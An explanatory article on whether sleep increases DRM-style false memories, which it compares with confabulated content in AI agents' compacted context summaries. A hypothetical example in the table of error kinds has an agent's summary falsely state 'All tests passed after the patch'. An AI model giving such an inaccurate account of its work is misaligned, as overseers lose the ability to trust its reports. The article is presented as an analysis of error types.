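# Sleep-enhanced false memories and confabulated content in AI context summaries

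## False memories in people and summaries in AI agents

A false memory is a recollection of something that never happened or that happened differently. Psychologists usually produce false memories in the laboratory with the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) task. A participant studies a list of related words, such as *nurse, sick, lawyer, medicine, health, hospital, dentist, physician*. The list leaves out *doctor*, the word that connects them. People who then try to write down the words they studied often include *doctor*. *Data from "A Registered Report Testing the Effect of Sleep on DRM False Memory"* (Mak, 2024) gives a rate of 60% for this list, based on norms from a longer version of the list and an immediate test.

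The missing theme word is the *lure*. Any other unlisted word that a person recalls is an *intrusion*. The lure fits the *gist* of the list, meaning its general theme rather than its exact words. Many researchers think that sleep helps the brain keep the gist of an experience, so sleep might also increase false memories of lures. In *A registered report testing the effect of sleep on Deese-Roediger-McDermott false memory*, Mak, O'Hagan and colleagues (2023) counted about ten earlier studies of overnight sleep. Some found more false memory after sleep, some found less, and some found no overall difference.

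AI agents have a similar problem. An agent is a program that carries out a task by repeatedly calling a large language model and acting on the output. When the text of its work grows too long for the model to process, the agent continues from a shorter version, usually a model-written summary. The summary can omit things or contain confabulation, which is false content that reads as a record of what happened but is produced without intent to deceive.

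### Recall and recognition

Roediger and McDermott (1995) introduced the modern form of the task in *Creating False Memories*, reviving a neglected procedure that Deese had published in 1959. They read six lists of twelve words aloud to 36 students. After each list, the students took a *free recall* test, in which they had two and a half minutes to write down every word they could remember and were told not to guess. They wrote the lure for 40% of the lists, about as often as they wrote words from the middle of a list. They wrote other words that weren't on the list for only 14% of the lists, so they were not just writing whatever came to mind.

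In a *recognition* test, the experimenter shows a series of words, some from the lists and some new, and the participant judges each one old or new. The same students called 86% of the studied words and 84% of the lures old. They were sure that more than half of the lures were old. They accepted only 2% of unrelated new words, and 21% of new words with a weak link to one of the lists (such as *floor* for the *chair* list).

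In a second experiment with 15-word lists, false recall rose to 55%. Roediger and McDermott also asked the students whether they *remembered* each word, meaning that they could relive the moment they heard it, or just *knew* that it had been on the list. For lists they had already tried to recall, the students chose "remember" for 72% of the lures they recognised, the same share as for words they had heard. The only student who never recalled a lure said the lists seemed designed to make her think of a missing word. The researchers replaced her data with another student's.

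A recall test can distort a recognition test that follows it, since people may recognise a word because they wrote it down earlier. Chang, Brainerd and colleagues (2025), in *How gist and association affect false memory*, therefore tested 530 students on 55 lists with recognition alone. The students accepted 60% of the lures and 66% of the studied words, compared with 59% and 80% in older norms that included prior recall. So the high rate for lures holds up, but the older norms overstated people's accuracy on studied words.

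The rate of false recall varies greatly with the procedure. Mak and colleagues showed participants 20 lists of eight words each, then tested their recall of all the lists together at the end. Participants falsely recalled an average of 2.58 of the 20 lures, or 13%. A figure such as 60% for *doctor* applies to one list under one set of conditions and is not a general human error rate.

### The sleep-wake design

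To test whether sleep changes this, researchers usually compare two groups over a 12-hour gap. The Sleep group studies the lists at 9 pm and takes the test at 9 am the next day. The Wake group studies the lists at 9 am and takes the test at 9 pm.

The trouble is that these groups differ in more than sleep. One takes the test in the morning and the other in the evening, and people may simply recall differently at those hours. Mak and colleagues dealt with this by adding two groups who took the test immediately after studying, one at 9 am and one at 9 pm. Any difference between the immediate groups must come from something other than a night's sleep between study and test. The quantity of interest is then a difference between differences:

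(Sleep group − Wake group) − (immediate morning group − immediate evening group)

If the Sleep group recalls more lures than the Wake group, and the morning group does not show the same advantage over the evening group, time of day is a poor explanation. This control mattered because, even among people who took the test immediately, the evening group produced more intrusions than the morning group, which Mak and colleagues had not expected. McKeon, Pace-Schott and Spencer (2012) had used a similar design earlier in *Interaction of Sleep and Emotional Content on the Production of False Memories*, with a 20-minute delay for the control groups.

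The participants in the 2023 experiment were aged 18 to 25 and worked online without supervision. The researchers excluded anyone in the Wake group who had napped, anyone in the Sleep group who had slept badly or for less than six hours, and anyone in either group who had drunk alcohol between sessions. That left 488 people. The Sleep group took in very little new information overnight, while the Wake group spent the day reading, talking and encountering other words. Mak and colleagues therefore say that their experiment cannot separate the effect of sleep on memory from the effect of taking in less new information.

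### Why people remember the lure

Fuzzy-trace theory assumes that people store two records of the same experience in parallel. A *verbatim trace* holds surface details, such as the exact word and how it looked or sounded. A *gist trace* holds the meaning. Liu and Brainerd (2026), in *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model*, give the example of a person who has read *pine*, *oak* and *willow* and now sees *maple* on a test. A person who can retrieve the verbatim traces can recall the three words and reject *maple*. With only the gist trace, that the words were names of trees, *maple* seems right. A strong gist trace can even produce a vivid but illusory memory of having seen the word, which Liu and Brainerd call phantom recollection and which would account for those "remember" answers. Verbatim traces become inaccessible sooner than gist traces, so people should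 rely more on gist as time passes, which favors accepting the lure.

Under this theory, the effect of sleep on false memories depends on which trace sleep strengthens. People should recall more lures in the morning if sleep mainly strengthens gist traces, and fewer if it mainly strengthens verbatim traces. Sleep might also strengthen both, equally or unequally, and Mak and colleagues conclude that the theory as it stands gives no clear prediction.

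The activation/monitoring framework treats memory as a network in which each word is a node linked to its associates, with no separate gist trace. Reading *nurse* activates its node, and some of that activation spreads to *doctor*. *Hospital* and *sick* add more. By the end of the list, *doctor* may be as active as words the person actually read. At the test, people have to judge whether they saw a word or only thought of it. Psychologists call this judgment *source monitoring*, and when it fails, people falsely remember the lure. Deese's original data fit the activation half of the account well. Roediger and McDermott report that he found a correlation of .87 between how readily a list's words made people think of the lure in free association and how often people falsely recalled it. His list for *butterfly*, whose words seldom bring *butterfly* to mind, produced no false recalls.

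Some experiments suggest that activation spreads more freely during sleep. If it does, then under this framework sleep should increase false memory. The effect on recall of the studied words is less certain, because more total activation would help people recall them, but the same amount spread more thinly might not.

The evidence does not clearly favour either theory. Chang and colleagues had people rate how coherent each list was in meaning, and compared those ratings with the strength of the associations. Meaning best predicted false recognition, while association best predicted immediate false recall. But the researchers also cite an experiment that varied the two properties independently and found that only meaning affected ordinary free recall, which is evidence against the idea that each theory applies to its own kind of test.

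The third account, "information overlap to abstract" (iOtA), is specifically about sleep. *How Memory Replay in Sleep Boosts Creative Problem-Solving* (Lewis, Knoblich and Poe, 2018) illustrates it with birthday parties. During deep (slow-wave) sleep, the brain replays recent memories. When it replays several parties close together, the elements they share, such as cake, presents and balloons, become active each time, and their connections strengthen. The details of any single party aren't strengthened in this way, and they fade, leaving general knowledge of birthday parties. Lewis and colleagues also describe this as a form of compression, since similar things take less room when the brain stores them together.

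In a word list, the shared element would be *doctor*, so the model predicts more lures after sleep. But Lewis and colleagues point out that *doctor* was never on the list, whereas cake really was at the parties. Replay can strengthen what memories have in common, but here the common element has to come from what the person already knew about nurses and hospitals. They think the DRM task is unlikely to test the same mechanism as experiments in which people see the underlying pattern on nearly every trial. A DRM result in either direction is therefore weaker evidence about the overlap model than it may seem.

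Other researchers expect sleep to *reduce* false memory. As Mak and colleagues explain the reasoning, people who remember *nurse* and *hospital* better after sleep should more easily notice that *doctor* was not among the studied words. Two groups reach this conclusion from opposite premises. Fenn and colleagues suppose that sleep preserves the sensory details of each word, which makes studied words easier to tell from lures, while Lo and colleagues suppose that sleep prunes those details, which makes the studied words easier to retrieve. Both accounts predict that people will falsely remember fewer lures after sleep, so counting lures cannot show which is right.

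It also cannot distinguish the overlap model from activation/monitoring, since both allow for an increase. The two differ on words other than the lure. Activation could also spread from *nurse* to *gentle*, which is unrelated to the rest of the list, while the overlap model concerns only what the words share. This difference is one reason to count intrusions as well as lures.

### How compaction works

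A language model reads text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *context window* is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at one time. Models also tend to reason less well as their input grows, so the useful limit is often lower than the official one. In *compaction*, an agent replaces its accumulated history with a shorter version. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a short session in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

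A user asks the agent to fix a TypeError in main.py. The agent sends this request to the model, along with its standing instructions and descriptions of its tools. The model responds with a command to read the file, and the agent runs it and adds the file's contents to the history. On the next call, the model locates the problem on line 42 and issues a patch, which the agent applies. The model then issues a command to run the test suite. The test output is very long and pushes the history past a threshold that the developers have set somewhat below the size of the context window.

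The agent now compacts the history by sending all of it to the model with a fixed instruction to summarise it. The summary replaces the history, and the agent carries on with the task. From then on, the summary is the model's only information about the session. If it omits the test failures, the model may never fix them, and if it omits the decision about line 42, the model may have to work that out again.

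Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, measured how much four open-weight models of 8 to 120 billion parameters shortened a history when summarizing it. The models reduced about 98,000 tokens to about 3,000 on average, or 3%. Asking for a very detailed summary made little difference. Repeating the same request on the same history produced a different summary each time, and the summaries varied more as the history grew longer.

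Agents commonly keep the full record of the session on disk. This *stored transcript* survives compaction, but the model no longer reads it, because rereading it would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that if an agent used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to condense an 800,000-token history to 100,000 tokens again for every question, each question would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes. So agents carry the summary forward, and when the history fills up again, the next summary is based partly on the previous one. Codex displays a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

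Some systems shorten the history by *selection*, dropping whole messages or old tool outputs and keeping the rest word for word. Claude Code and OpenCode, two other coding agents, combine such pruning with model-written summaries. Selection can omit a great deal, but every sentence it keeps was in the original. Deleting single words is less safe, since a missing "not" can reverse a sentence. A system that writes new text can also add false content that was never in the original. Tirmazi and colleagues build a formal theory on the difference between selecting text and writing it anew, in which the agent must choose the shortened version before it learns the next question.

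### Three kinds of error

People's mistakes in the DRM task and mistakes in a summary can be divided into the same two kinds. An *omission* is a missing true detail. A *false addition* is a detail that was not in the original, which may fit the original's theme or be arbitrary. The coding session examples are hypothetical.

| Kind of error | DRM task | Summary of the coding session |
|---|---|---|
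| Omission | The person does not write *hospital*, which was on the list | The test failures are missing |
| Gist-consistent false addition | The person writes *doctor* | "All tests passed after the patch" |
| Arbitrary false addition | The person writes *bicycle* | A mention of changes to a payments database that the session never touched |

A changed detail, such as line 24 instead of line 42, counts twice because the true detail is missing and a false one has replaced it.

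Omissions are by far the most common error in people. In the experiment by Mak and colleagues, participants who waited 12 hours recalled on average fewer than 20 of the 160 words. False additions are rarer, but the ones that fit the gist are hard to notice. A bug fix normally ends with passing tests, so a reader of the summary has no reason to question a false claim that the tests passed, whereas a mention of the payments database would look strange.

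An intrusion count is only a rough measure of arbitrary error, because the line between gist-consistent and arbitrary errors is less sharp than it looks in the table. Scorers in the DRM task count one lure per list and treat every other false word as an intrusion. When a list contained *pollution* and a participant wrote *pollutant*, Mak and colleagues scored an intrusion, although the word plainly fits the theme. *Gentle*, which a person might get from *nurse*, would also count as an intrusion.

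Raw totals can also mislead about whether errors lean towards the gist. In the same experiment, people recalled an average of 2.58 lures, while each of the four groups averaged more than four intrusions per person. The lures were still heavily overrepresented, because there were only 20 of them, whereas an intrusion could be any other word in English. It is even harder to tell whether false additions in summaries lean towards the gist, because nobody can list in advance all the plausible things that a summary might wrongly include.

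### What differs between a brain and a summary

Researchers cannot inspect a person's memory during sleep; they can only test the person later and infer what happened. The error may have arisen during study, overnight or during recall. Diekelmann, Landolt and colleagues (2008) designed the experiments in *Sleep Loss Produces False Memories* to address this uncertainty, testing whether sleep reorganises a memory into a lasting false one or whether a lack of sleep merely impairs retrieval at the test. With an AI agent's summary, an investigator can compare the text with the stored transcript and find the sentence that introduced the false detail.

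The timing also differs. Current theories of memory describe a slow transformation from episodic to more abstract memories, while a model writes a summary in one pass, in seconds or minutes. In fuzzy-trace theory, memories of the gist and of the exact words coexist for a while, so a person who can still retrieve *pine*, *oak* and *willow* can use them to reject *maple*. After compaction by summary, the model has no separate record of the exact words in its context window. The stored transcript still contains them, often intact, but the agent or someone else has to go back and read them to correct the summary.

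## Word-list experiments on sleep and false recall

The first experiments on sleep and DRM false memories had conflicting results, and most were small. The two largest, with 488 and 398 participants, did not find a general increase in lure recall after sleep, but both found narrower effects.

### The first recall experiments

Payne, Schacter and colleagues (2009), in *The role of sleep in false memory formation*, played recordings of eight 12-word lists to students at two Boston-area colleges. Twelve hours later, the students had ten minutes to write down every word they could remember. Of the eight lures, the 68 students who had slept wrote down an average of 3.6, and the 72 who had been awake all day wrote down 2.9. If sleep made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 200 (p = .005). The sleepers also recalled more of the 96 studied words, 21.9 against 15.7.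 Both groups produced about the same number of intrusions (5.6 and 6.2), so the sleepers were not just writing down whatever came to mind.

Two more groups, at one of the colleges, took the test 20 minutes after hearing the lists. They recalled 3.4 lures in the morning and 3.7 in the evening, about as many as the sleepers recalled after 12 hours. Compared with these groups, people who stayed awake for the day recalled 22% fewer lures, while people who slept overnight recalled 2% more, a difference well within chance. Those who stayed awake also recalled 43% fewer studied words, and the sleepers recalled 29% fewer.

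Payne and colleagues considered their nap experiment more convincing. Thirty students heard the lists at noon and took the test at 6:30 pm. In between, 16 napped for an average of 88 minutes and 14 watched a film. The nappers recalled 4.3 lures and the film group 2.9, but both groups recalled almost the same number of studied words (26.6 and 26.4). Time of day can't explain the difference in lures, since both groups followed the same schedule. But with so few people, the true difference could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 2.6 lures. Nobody in this experiment took the test straight after studying, so it is unclear whether the nap added lures or the film group lost them.

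Payne and colleagues also recorded brain waves during sleep. Students who had more slow-wave sleep recalled fewer studied words, both overnight (r = −.47) and after the nap (r = −.54), although other kinds of memory usually benefit from slow-wave sleep. The more important question for the overlap model, which attributes the extraction of common elements to slow-wave sleep, is whether these students also recalled more lures. The researchers couldn't answer it because four out of five overnight participants recalled either four or five lures, which left too little variation to detect a correlation.

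McKeon and colleagues found a much larger gap with ten 10-word lists. Their Sleep group recalled 2.27 lures and their Wake group 0.80. But each group had only 15 people, who had chosen their group to suit their schedules. The Sleep group also recalled 6.5 more studied words, and after the researchers adjusted for this, the difference in lures was no longer statistically significant (p = .078). Half of the lists had a negative emotional theme. The Sleep group recalled more studied words only from the neutral lists but more lures from both kinds, so recall of lures did not simply rise with recall of studied words.

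In a third recall experiment, Diekelmann, Born and Wagner (2010) found more false recall after sleep only among people whose memory for the lists was poor. According to Newbury and Monaghan's *When does sleep affect veridical and false memory consolidation?* (2018), low performers recalled an average of 2.86 lures after sleep and 1.00 after a day awake, while high performers recalled 1.64 after sleep and 2.27 after wakefulness. Dividing a small sample into subgroups can easily produce a pattern like this by chance, and a larger replication 16 years later did not find the same pattern.

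### Recognition experiments

Studies that used recognition tests mostly found no increase in false recognition after sleep. Diekelmann and colleagues had people study 18 lists of 15 words and tested their recognition nine hours later. People who had slept through the night accepted 77% of the lures as old, compared with 75% for people who had spent a normal day awake and 88% for people who had stayed up all night.

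The researchers ran another experiment to separate an effect on memory from an effect on judgment during the test. People either slept or stayed awake on the first night, and everyone slept on the second. Both groups accepted 80% of the lures. When everyone slept on the first night and one group stayed up on the second, the sleepless group accepted 86% and the rested group 76%. In the last experiment, caffeine an hour before the test reduced false recognition from 83% to 74% in people who had been up all night. These results suggest that tired people judge words badly, and give no sign that sleep after learning creates false memories.

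Fenn and colleagues (2009) found that people accepted fewer lures after sleep in each of three experiments. According to figures collected by Newbury and Monaghan, the Sleep groups accepted 69%, 74% and 63% of the lures, while the Wake groups accepted 76%, 86% and 73%. Some of this difference may reflect caution about calling any word old, rather than memory, since the Sleep group in the third experiment also accepted fewer new words unrelated to the lists (21% against 31%). That explanation works less well for the second experiment, where the groups differed by 12 points on lures but only four on new words. Lo, Sim and Chee (2014) found a similar decrease in older adults, from 87% to 73%.

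Two recognition experiments with shorter lists found large increases in false recognition after sleep, from 57% to 73% overnight and from 62% to 74% after a nap. Early reports found a decrease. Sleep could plausibly reduce false recognition while increasing false recall if it improves source monitoring, which should help most in a recognition test, where the word is in front of the person. In free recall, people have to come up with their own cues, and those cues can lead them to the lure. But Mak and colleagues are sceptical of the early reports, at least in young adults. They know of no factor in DRM research without a sleep component that pushes recall and recognition in opposite directions.

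### The meta-analysis

Newbury and Monaghan combined 13 experiments with 596 participants. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between the Sleep and Wake groups in units of standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A positive value means more false memories of lures after sleep. (They counted the low and high performers of Diekelmann, Born and Wagner as two experiments.)

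| Experiments included | Number | *g* for lures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13 | 0.129 | −0.282 to 0.539 |
| Recall tests | 5 | 0.606 | 0.020 to 1.192 |
| Recognition tests | 8 | −0.150 | −0.626 to 0.327 |
| 10-word lists | 3 | 0.920 | 0.541 to 1.300 |
| 12-word lists | 5 | 0.315 | −0.277 to 0.908 |
| 15-word lists | 5 | −0.495 | −0.818 to −0.172 |

The overall effect is small, and its confidence interval includes zero. The results varied far more than chance would explain, so their average doesn't mean much. The difference between recall and recognition just missed statistical significance (p = .055). List length was the clearest moderator, meaning a feature of the experiments associated with larger or smaller effects. People who slept had more false memories than people who stayed awake when the lists had 10 words, and fewer when the lists had 15. There was no detectable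 difference based on the number of lists, their emotional content, whether the words were spoken or written, or whether people napped or slept overnight.

Newbury and Monaghan explain the role of list length in terms of spreading activation. Fifteen related words activate the lure so strongly that everyone is likely to remember it, whether or not they sleep. Ten words activate it weakly, so sleep can make a difference. This might explain why the increase disappears with longer lists, but not why it turns into a decrease.

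List length also varied with test type and laboratory. All five experiments with 15-word lists used recognition tests, so Newbury and Monaghan repeated the analysis with recognition experiments alone and found the same pattern. But every recognition experiment with 10-word or 12-word lists came from Monaghan's own group, while those with 15-word lists all came from elsewhere. Any other difference in how the laboratories worked could have produced the same result. Only three experiments used 10-word lists, and one of them was McKeon and colleagues' study, which had 15 people per group.

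Regardless of the experiment's design, sleepers falsely remembered slightly fewer words that were unrelated to the lists (95% interval for *g*: −0.333 to −0.022). The results varied between experiments by about as much as chance alone would produce. This finding attracted less attention than the findings about lures, but later studies support it better.

### The registered report

Mak and colleagues tested the prediction about short lists in a registered report, a study whose plan a journal reviews before the researchers collect any data. The researchers then can't choose the analysis that gives the most interesting result. Mak and colleagues calculated that detecting an effect of half a standard deviation takes at least 65 people per group, whereas the median group in earlier studies had about 28. Their Sleep and Wake groups had 120 people each, and the two groups tested immediately had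 124 each. Their eight-word lists were shorter than any in the meta-analysis, so if short lists reveal an effect of sleep, it should have appeared here.

The first three columns of numbers below are the published group averages. The last two are calculated from them.

| Group | Studied words | Lures | Intrusions | Share of recalled words that were right | Share of errors that were lures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
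| Immediate, morning | 21.18 | 2.41 | 4.67 | 75% | 34% |
| Immediate, evening | 24.36 | 2.69 | 5.62 | 75% | 32% |
| Sleep | 17.33 | 2.73 | 6.78 | 65% | 29% |
| Wake | 13.41 | 2.51 | 10.10 | 52% | 20% |

#### Lures

The Sleep group recalled 2.73 of 20 possible lures and the Wake group 2.51, a difference of roughly 0.1 standard deviations (95% interval about −0.16 to 0.35). The meta-analysis had estimated the effect for 10-word lists at 0.92, with an interval starting at 0.54. The choice of list affected false recall far more than sleep did. Mak reports that after 12 hours, 26% of participants recalled the lure *cold* and 7% recalled *rubbish*.

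Correcting for time of day raises the estimated difference between the Sleep and Wake groups from 0.22 to 0.50 lures, because among people tested immediately, the morning group recalled 0.28 fewer lures than the evening group. More than half of the corrected difference therefore comes from the immediate groups, who had not slept between study and test. On these raw counts, neither the corrected difference (p = .160) nor the uncorrected one (p = .293) was statistically significant.

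Mak and colleagues nevertheless report greater false recall after sleep, because their main analysis adjusted for intrusions. They had committed in advance to making this adjustment if the groups differed in intrusions, which they did. People who produced many intrusions also tended to recall more lures. The Wake group had more intrusions, so it would be expected to recall more lures too, but it did not. With the adjustment, the gap between the Sleep and Wake groups became just significant (p = .045), as did the difference between differences (p = .041).

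The adjusted result, however, compares how likely people are to recall the lure with and without sleep when they make the same number of other errors. Sleep may itself affect how many other errors people make, so holding that number fixed no longer gives the total effect of sleep on lures. Mak and colleagues acknowledge that their finding is "relative in nature". The unadjusted comparison tests whether people wake up with more false memories of this kind, and it is not significant.

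#### The Bayes factors

The researchers had also planned to calculate Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The Bayes factor for the difference between differences in lures was 0.077, meaning the data were about 13 times more likely without such an effect. For the Sleep and Wake groups alone, it was 0.00193, meaning the data were about 500 times more likely if the groups did not differ. Both values come from the adjusted analysis, which also gave p-values just under .05.

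It looks contradictory, but much of the disagreement comes from the method of approximation. It uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises a model for each additional parameter. With one additional parameter, the Bayes factor is roughly

exp(*z*²/2) / √*n*

where *z* is the size of the effect in standard errors and *n* is the number of observations. In this case *z* was 2.05, so the numerator is about 8. If each of the 9,760 outcomes (488 people times 20 lures) counts as an observation, the denominator is about 99, and the result is 0.08, close to the published figure. But 20 answers from one person are not 20 independent pieces of evidence. Counting the 488 people instead gives about 0.37, which is only weak evidence against an effect.

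The same method gave odds of more than 50 to 1 *against* a benefit of sleep for studied words. Psychologists have found that benefit many times, and its p-value here was .005. Mak and colleagues note that the approximation is controversial because it favours the simpler model, and they rely on the p-values while urging caution. That seems reasonable, though the p-values for lures are borderline. The Bayes factors favour no effect, but by much less than 500 to 1.

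#### Intrusions and studied words

The groups differed most clearly on the other words. The Sleep group recalled about four more studied words than the Wake group and produced about three fewer intrusions. Mak subtracts each person's intrusions from their correct words, which gives a score of 10.55 after sleep and 3.31 after a day awake.

Mak and colleagues analysed intrusions with a Poisson regression, which assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean. In the Wake group the mean was 10.1 and the variance about 186, because a few people wrote very long lists of wrong words. Ignoring the extra variance makes differences look more certain than they are. In a rough check using the published means and standard deviations, the Sleep and Wake groups differ by 2.2 standard errors, so that difference is probably still real. The two immediate groups differ by only 1.2 standard errors, so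 the apparent effect of time of day on intrusions may be chance. The difference between these two differences is about 1.4 standard errors, which is too little to establish that sleep reduced intrusions beyond any effect of time of day.

#### Accuracy and the kind of error

The last two columns of the table combine these counts. About 65% of the words the Sleep group wrote down were right, against 52% for the Wake group. The groups wrote almost the same number of words in total (26.8 and 26.0), so this isn't because the sleepers wrote only the words they felt sure of. But the Sleep group's errors were more likely to fit the gist of a list, with lures making up about 29% of them, against 20% for the Wake group.

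These percentages are ratios of group means, not averages of each person's ratio, so people who wrote many words count more heavily. Mak and colleagues also compared individual participants' ratios. The median was 0.61 lures per intrusion after sleep and 0.30 after a day awake, a statistically significant difference (p = .002).

Results from the groups tested immediately after studying suggest that sleep does not turn errors towards the gist. About a third of these groups' errors were already lures, slightly more than after sleep. The average number of lures hardly changed over 12 hours in either the Sleep or the Wake group. The Wake group's errors looked more arbitrary because it had about twice as many intrusions as the immediate groups, so lures made up a smaller share of its errors. The Sleep group's errors were closer to those of the immediate groups.

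Two exploratory analyses tested more directly whether sleep extracts the gist. In one, Mak and colleagues used a language model trained on word co-occurrence to measure how close each intrusion was in meaning to the nearest lure. If sleep had strengthened the themes of the lists, the sleepers' intrusions should have been closer, but they were not detectably so (average similarity 0.381 after sleep and 0.370 after a day awake, p = .383).

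The other analysis gave more support to the idea. In every group, people who recalled more words from a list were more likely to recall its lure, but this link was weaker in the Sleep group than in the Wake group. Perhaps the lure had become more independent of the individual words, as expected if the brain had stored the theme separately. In 2009, Payne and colleagues compared people rather than lists and found a similar pattern, with a correlation between studied words and lures of .55 after wakefulness and .34 after sleep. Neither team had designed its experiment to test for this pattern, and a weaker correlation can have many causes.

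### Two later experiments

Most of these experiments tested each person only once, so they couldn't show whether someone who recalled a lure in the morning had already falsely remembered it the night before. Conte, Malloggi and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep and False Memory Production*, tried to find out by testing some lists twice. Each participant studied eight 15-word lists before a night's sleep and eight others before a day awake, a week apart. They took a test on half of the lists straight after hearing them and a test on all of the lists twelve hours later. Eighteen people took recall tests and another 20 took recognition tests.

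Overall, sleep had no significant effect on false recall (p = .535), but the result depended on whether people had already been tested on the list. For lists they had not yet been tested on, people recalled more lures after sleep than after a day awake, in line with earlier recall studies. The pattern reversed for lists they had already been tested on, and most of the lures they recalled from these lists at the second test were ones they had also recalled at the first. Conte and colleagues conclude that sleep protects existing false memories from fading and does not produce new ones.

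The evidence for the first half of this pattern is weaker than the article suggests. For the lists without an earlier test, the article reports *t* = 1.77 and p = .016, but with 47 degrees of freedom, that *t* corresponds to a p-value of about .08. The interaction between sleep and earlier testing was stronger (p = .003), so sleep and wakefulness probably did differ in how an earlier test affected recall. With 18 people, though, this needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. In the recognition group, sleep had no significant effect on lures (p = .940). People produced more unrelated intrusions after a day awake, as in Mak and colleagues' experiment, and remembered more studied words after sleep in both kinds of test.

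Nagel, Sander and colleagues (2026), a team that included Diekelmann, report the larger replication of Diekelmann, Born and Wagner's experiment in *Sleep links gist abstraction to veridical memory*. They ran a preregistered online study with 104 people in the Sleep group, 101 in the Wake group, and 99 and 94 in the morning and evening control groups. Sleep had no overall effect on false memories. The original experiment had found that sleep increased false memories among people with poor memory performance, but the replication did not. When the researchers adjusted performance for intrusions, they found that sleep increased false memories among high performers.

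This is close to the opposite of the 2010 result. Nagel and colleagues suggest that sleep strengthens the gist of a list, which helps people recall the words that were on it but also leads them to the lure. That would fit the idea that one process supports both true and false memories. But sleep may affect how well people do on the later test, so the high performers in the Sleep and Wake groups may not be the same sort of people. Measuring memory before the interval would avoid this problem, although Conte and colleagues' results show that an earlier test can change what people recall later.

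Nagel and colleagues also found no effect of sleep on general memory performance, though most earlier recall studies did find one. Sleep may affect memory for these lists less than psychologists thought. Or something about this experiment may have hidden sleep's effects, in which case the lack of an effect on lures would be weaker evidence. Either way, the moderator changed direction between the original study and its replication, so we can't rely on it yet.

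### Adding false memories or preserving them

"Sleep-enhanced" false memory can mean that people have more false memories after sleeping than after an equal time awake, or that they have more than they had before they went to sleep. The early recall studies support the first claim, but none of the overnight studies gives good evidence for the second. Payne and colleagues' sleepers recalled 3.6 lures, compared with 3.4 and 3.7 in the groups tested after 20 minutes. McKeon and colleagues' Sleep group recalled 2.27, and their two control groups averaged about 2.2. In Mak and colleagues' experiment, the Sleep group recalled 2.73 and the evening group 2.69. In the first two studies, the sleep and wake groups differed because people who stayed awake recalled fewer lures than the control groups.

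Even when the averages are similar, some lures could have faded overnight while others appeared. To detect this, researchers would have to test the same person on the same list in the evening and again in the morning, but the first test would affect the second. Comparing separate groups avoids that problem but gives only averages. Conte and colleagues tested some lists twice and others only once, which is a sensible compromise, but this design would need far more than 18 people.

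It is also uncertain whether sleep itself causes the differences that do appear, since sleepers also take in less new information that could interfere with their memories. Payne and colleagues argue that reduced interference can't be the whole explanation, because it should have protected studied words as well as lures, yet their nappers recalled more lures and no more studied words. Mak and colleagues likewise think interference can explain their results for studied words and intrusions but not for lures. However, their data showed hardly any difference in lures, so the argument depends mostly on the nap experiment, which had 30 people.

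People's state during the test also matters, as Diekelmann and colleagues showed with participants who had stayed up all night. Ordinary morning and evening tests involve much smaller differences in alertness, and in the larger studies people reported similar sleepiness at both times. In McKeon and colleagues' study, however, the Sleep group felt sleepier at the test than the Wake group. Payne and colleagues accept that sleep may have affected retrieval rather than storage in their experiments.

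The word-list evidence suggests that people usually remember more of what they studied, and make fewer arbitrary errors, after sleep than after a day awake. False memories of the theme persist well overnight, and in some experiments they persist better than over a day awake. Sleep may also increase the number of these false memories, but any such increase in healthy young adults is probably much smaller than the early studies suggested.

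These experiments use lists that psychologists wrote to make people think of one missing word. Few experiences outside the laboratory have that structure. Van Rijn, Carter and colleagues (2017) used a story instead in *Sleep does not cause false memories on a story-based test of suggestibility*, because other researchers had questioned whether DRM errors arise in the same way as false memories in everyday life.

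## Experiments with stories and shapes

A summary of an agent's history resembles a retold story more than a word list. It describes events in order, with causes and results, and its writer can fill a gap with something plausible. So it matters whether the word-list results also hold for stories.

Van Rijn and colleagues played 94 people a short story about a couple, Anna and John, who see a boy calling for help as he goes down a steep slope on a bicycle. Everyone immediately typed out what they remembered. Twelve hours later, after a night's sleep or a day awake, they typed it out again and answered 20 questions. Fifteen were leading questions about things the story left open. In the story, for example, John worked in a bank, and one question was whether the husband was a bank director. On average, the sleepers agreed with 6.14 of the 15 suggestions and the people who had stayed awake agreed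 with 5.88, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

But people can agree with a suggestion without remembering what it describes. When the researchers told some participants that they had made several errors and repeated the questions, those participants agreed with more suggestions than before. Free recall avoids this problem because any false detail has to come from the participant.

### Bartlett's method

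The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett made story recall famous in his 1932 book *Remembering*. In the chapter *Experiments on Remembering* (reissued 1995), he describes having people study a story and write it down from memory, usually after 15 minutes and then at longer and longer intervals. His best-known story was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folktale in which two young men go to a river to hunt seals and meet warriors in canoes. His readers weren't used to its disjointed style. As time passed, they forgot some parts of the tale and changed others to fit what they expected of a story.

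Bartlett noticed that if people retold a story often, their version soon became fixed, but if they went a long time between retellings, it could keep changing almost indefinitely. *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing* reports a related effect on how much people remember, which usually increases from one test to the next when the gap is short and decreases when it is long.

For decades, nobody managed to replicate Bartlett's findings. Bergman and Roediger (1999) finally replicated them in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?* by following his procedure closely, testing people after 15 minutes, a week and six months. People forgot more of the story over time, and a growing share of what they recalled was distorted. At long delays they also added new material. *Misremembering Bartlett* (2002) argues that Bartlett's experiments don't show that memory is inherently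 unreliable, since he also described cases of detailed and accurate recall.

### "The War of the Ghosts" after a night's sleep

Denis, DiPietro and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep and retrieval practice both strengthen and distort story recollection*, used Bartlett's folktale to study sleep. Their team included Payne and Schacter, who had worked on the 2009 word-list experiments. At either 9 am or 9 pm, 114 Harvard students heard a recording of the story twice and then did 15 minutes of arithmetic. About half then left, while the rest spent ten minutes writing the story out from memory, which psychologists call *retrieval practice*. Everyone came back after 12 hours and wrote the story out, using the original words as far as they could. There were four groups of 27 to 30 people, divided by whether they had slept or stayed awake between sessions and whether they had already written the story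 out.

The researchers divided the story into 42 *propositions*, or small units of content, and matched each student's text against them. Two scorers sorted the recalled propositions into seven categories without knowing which group each student was in.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
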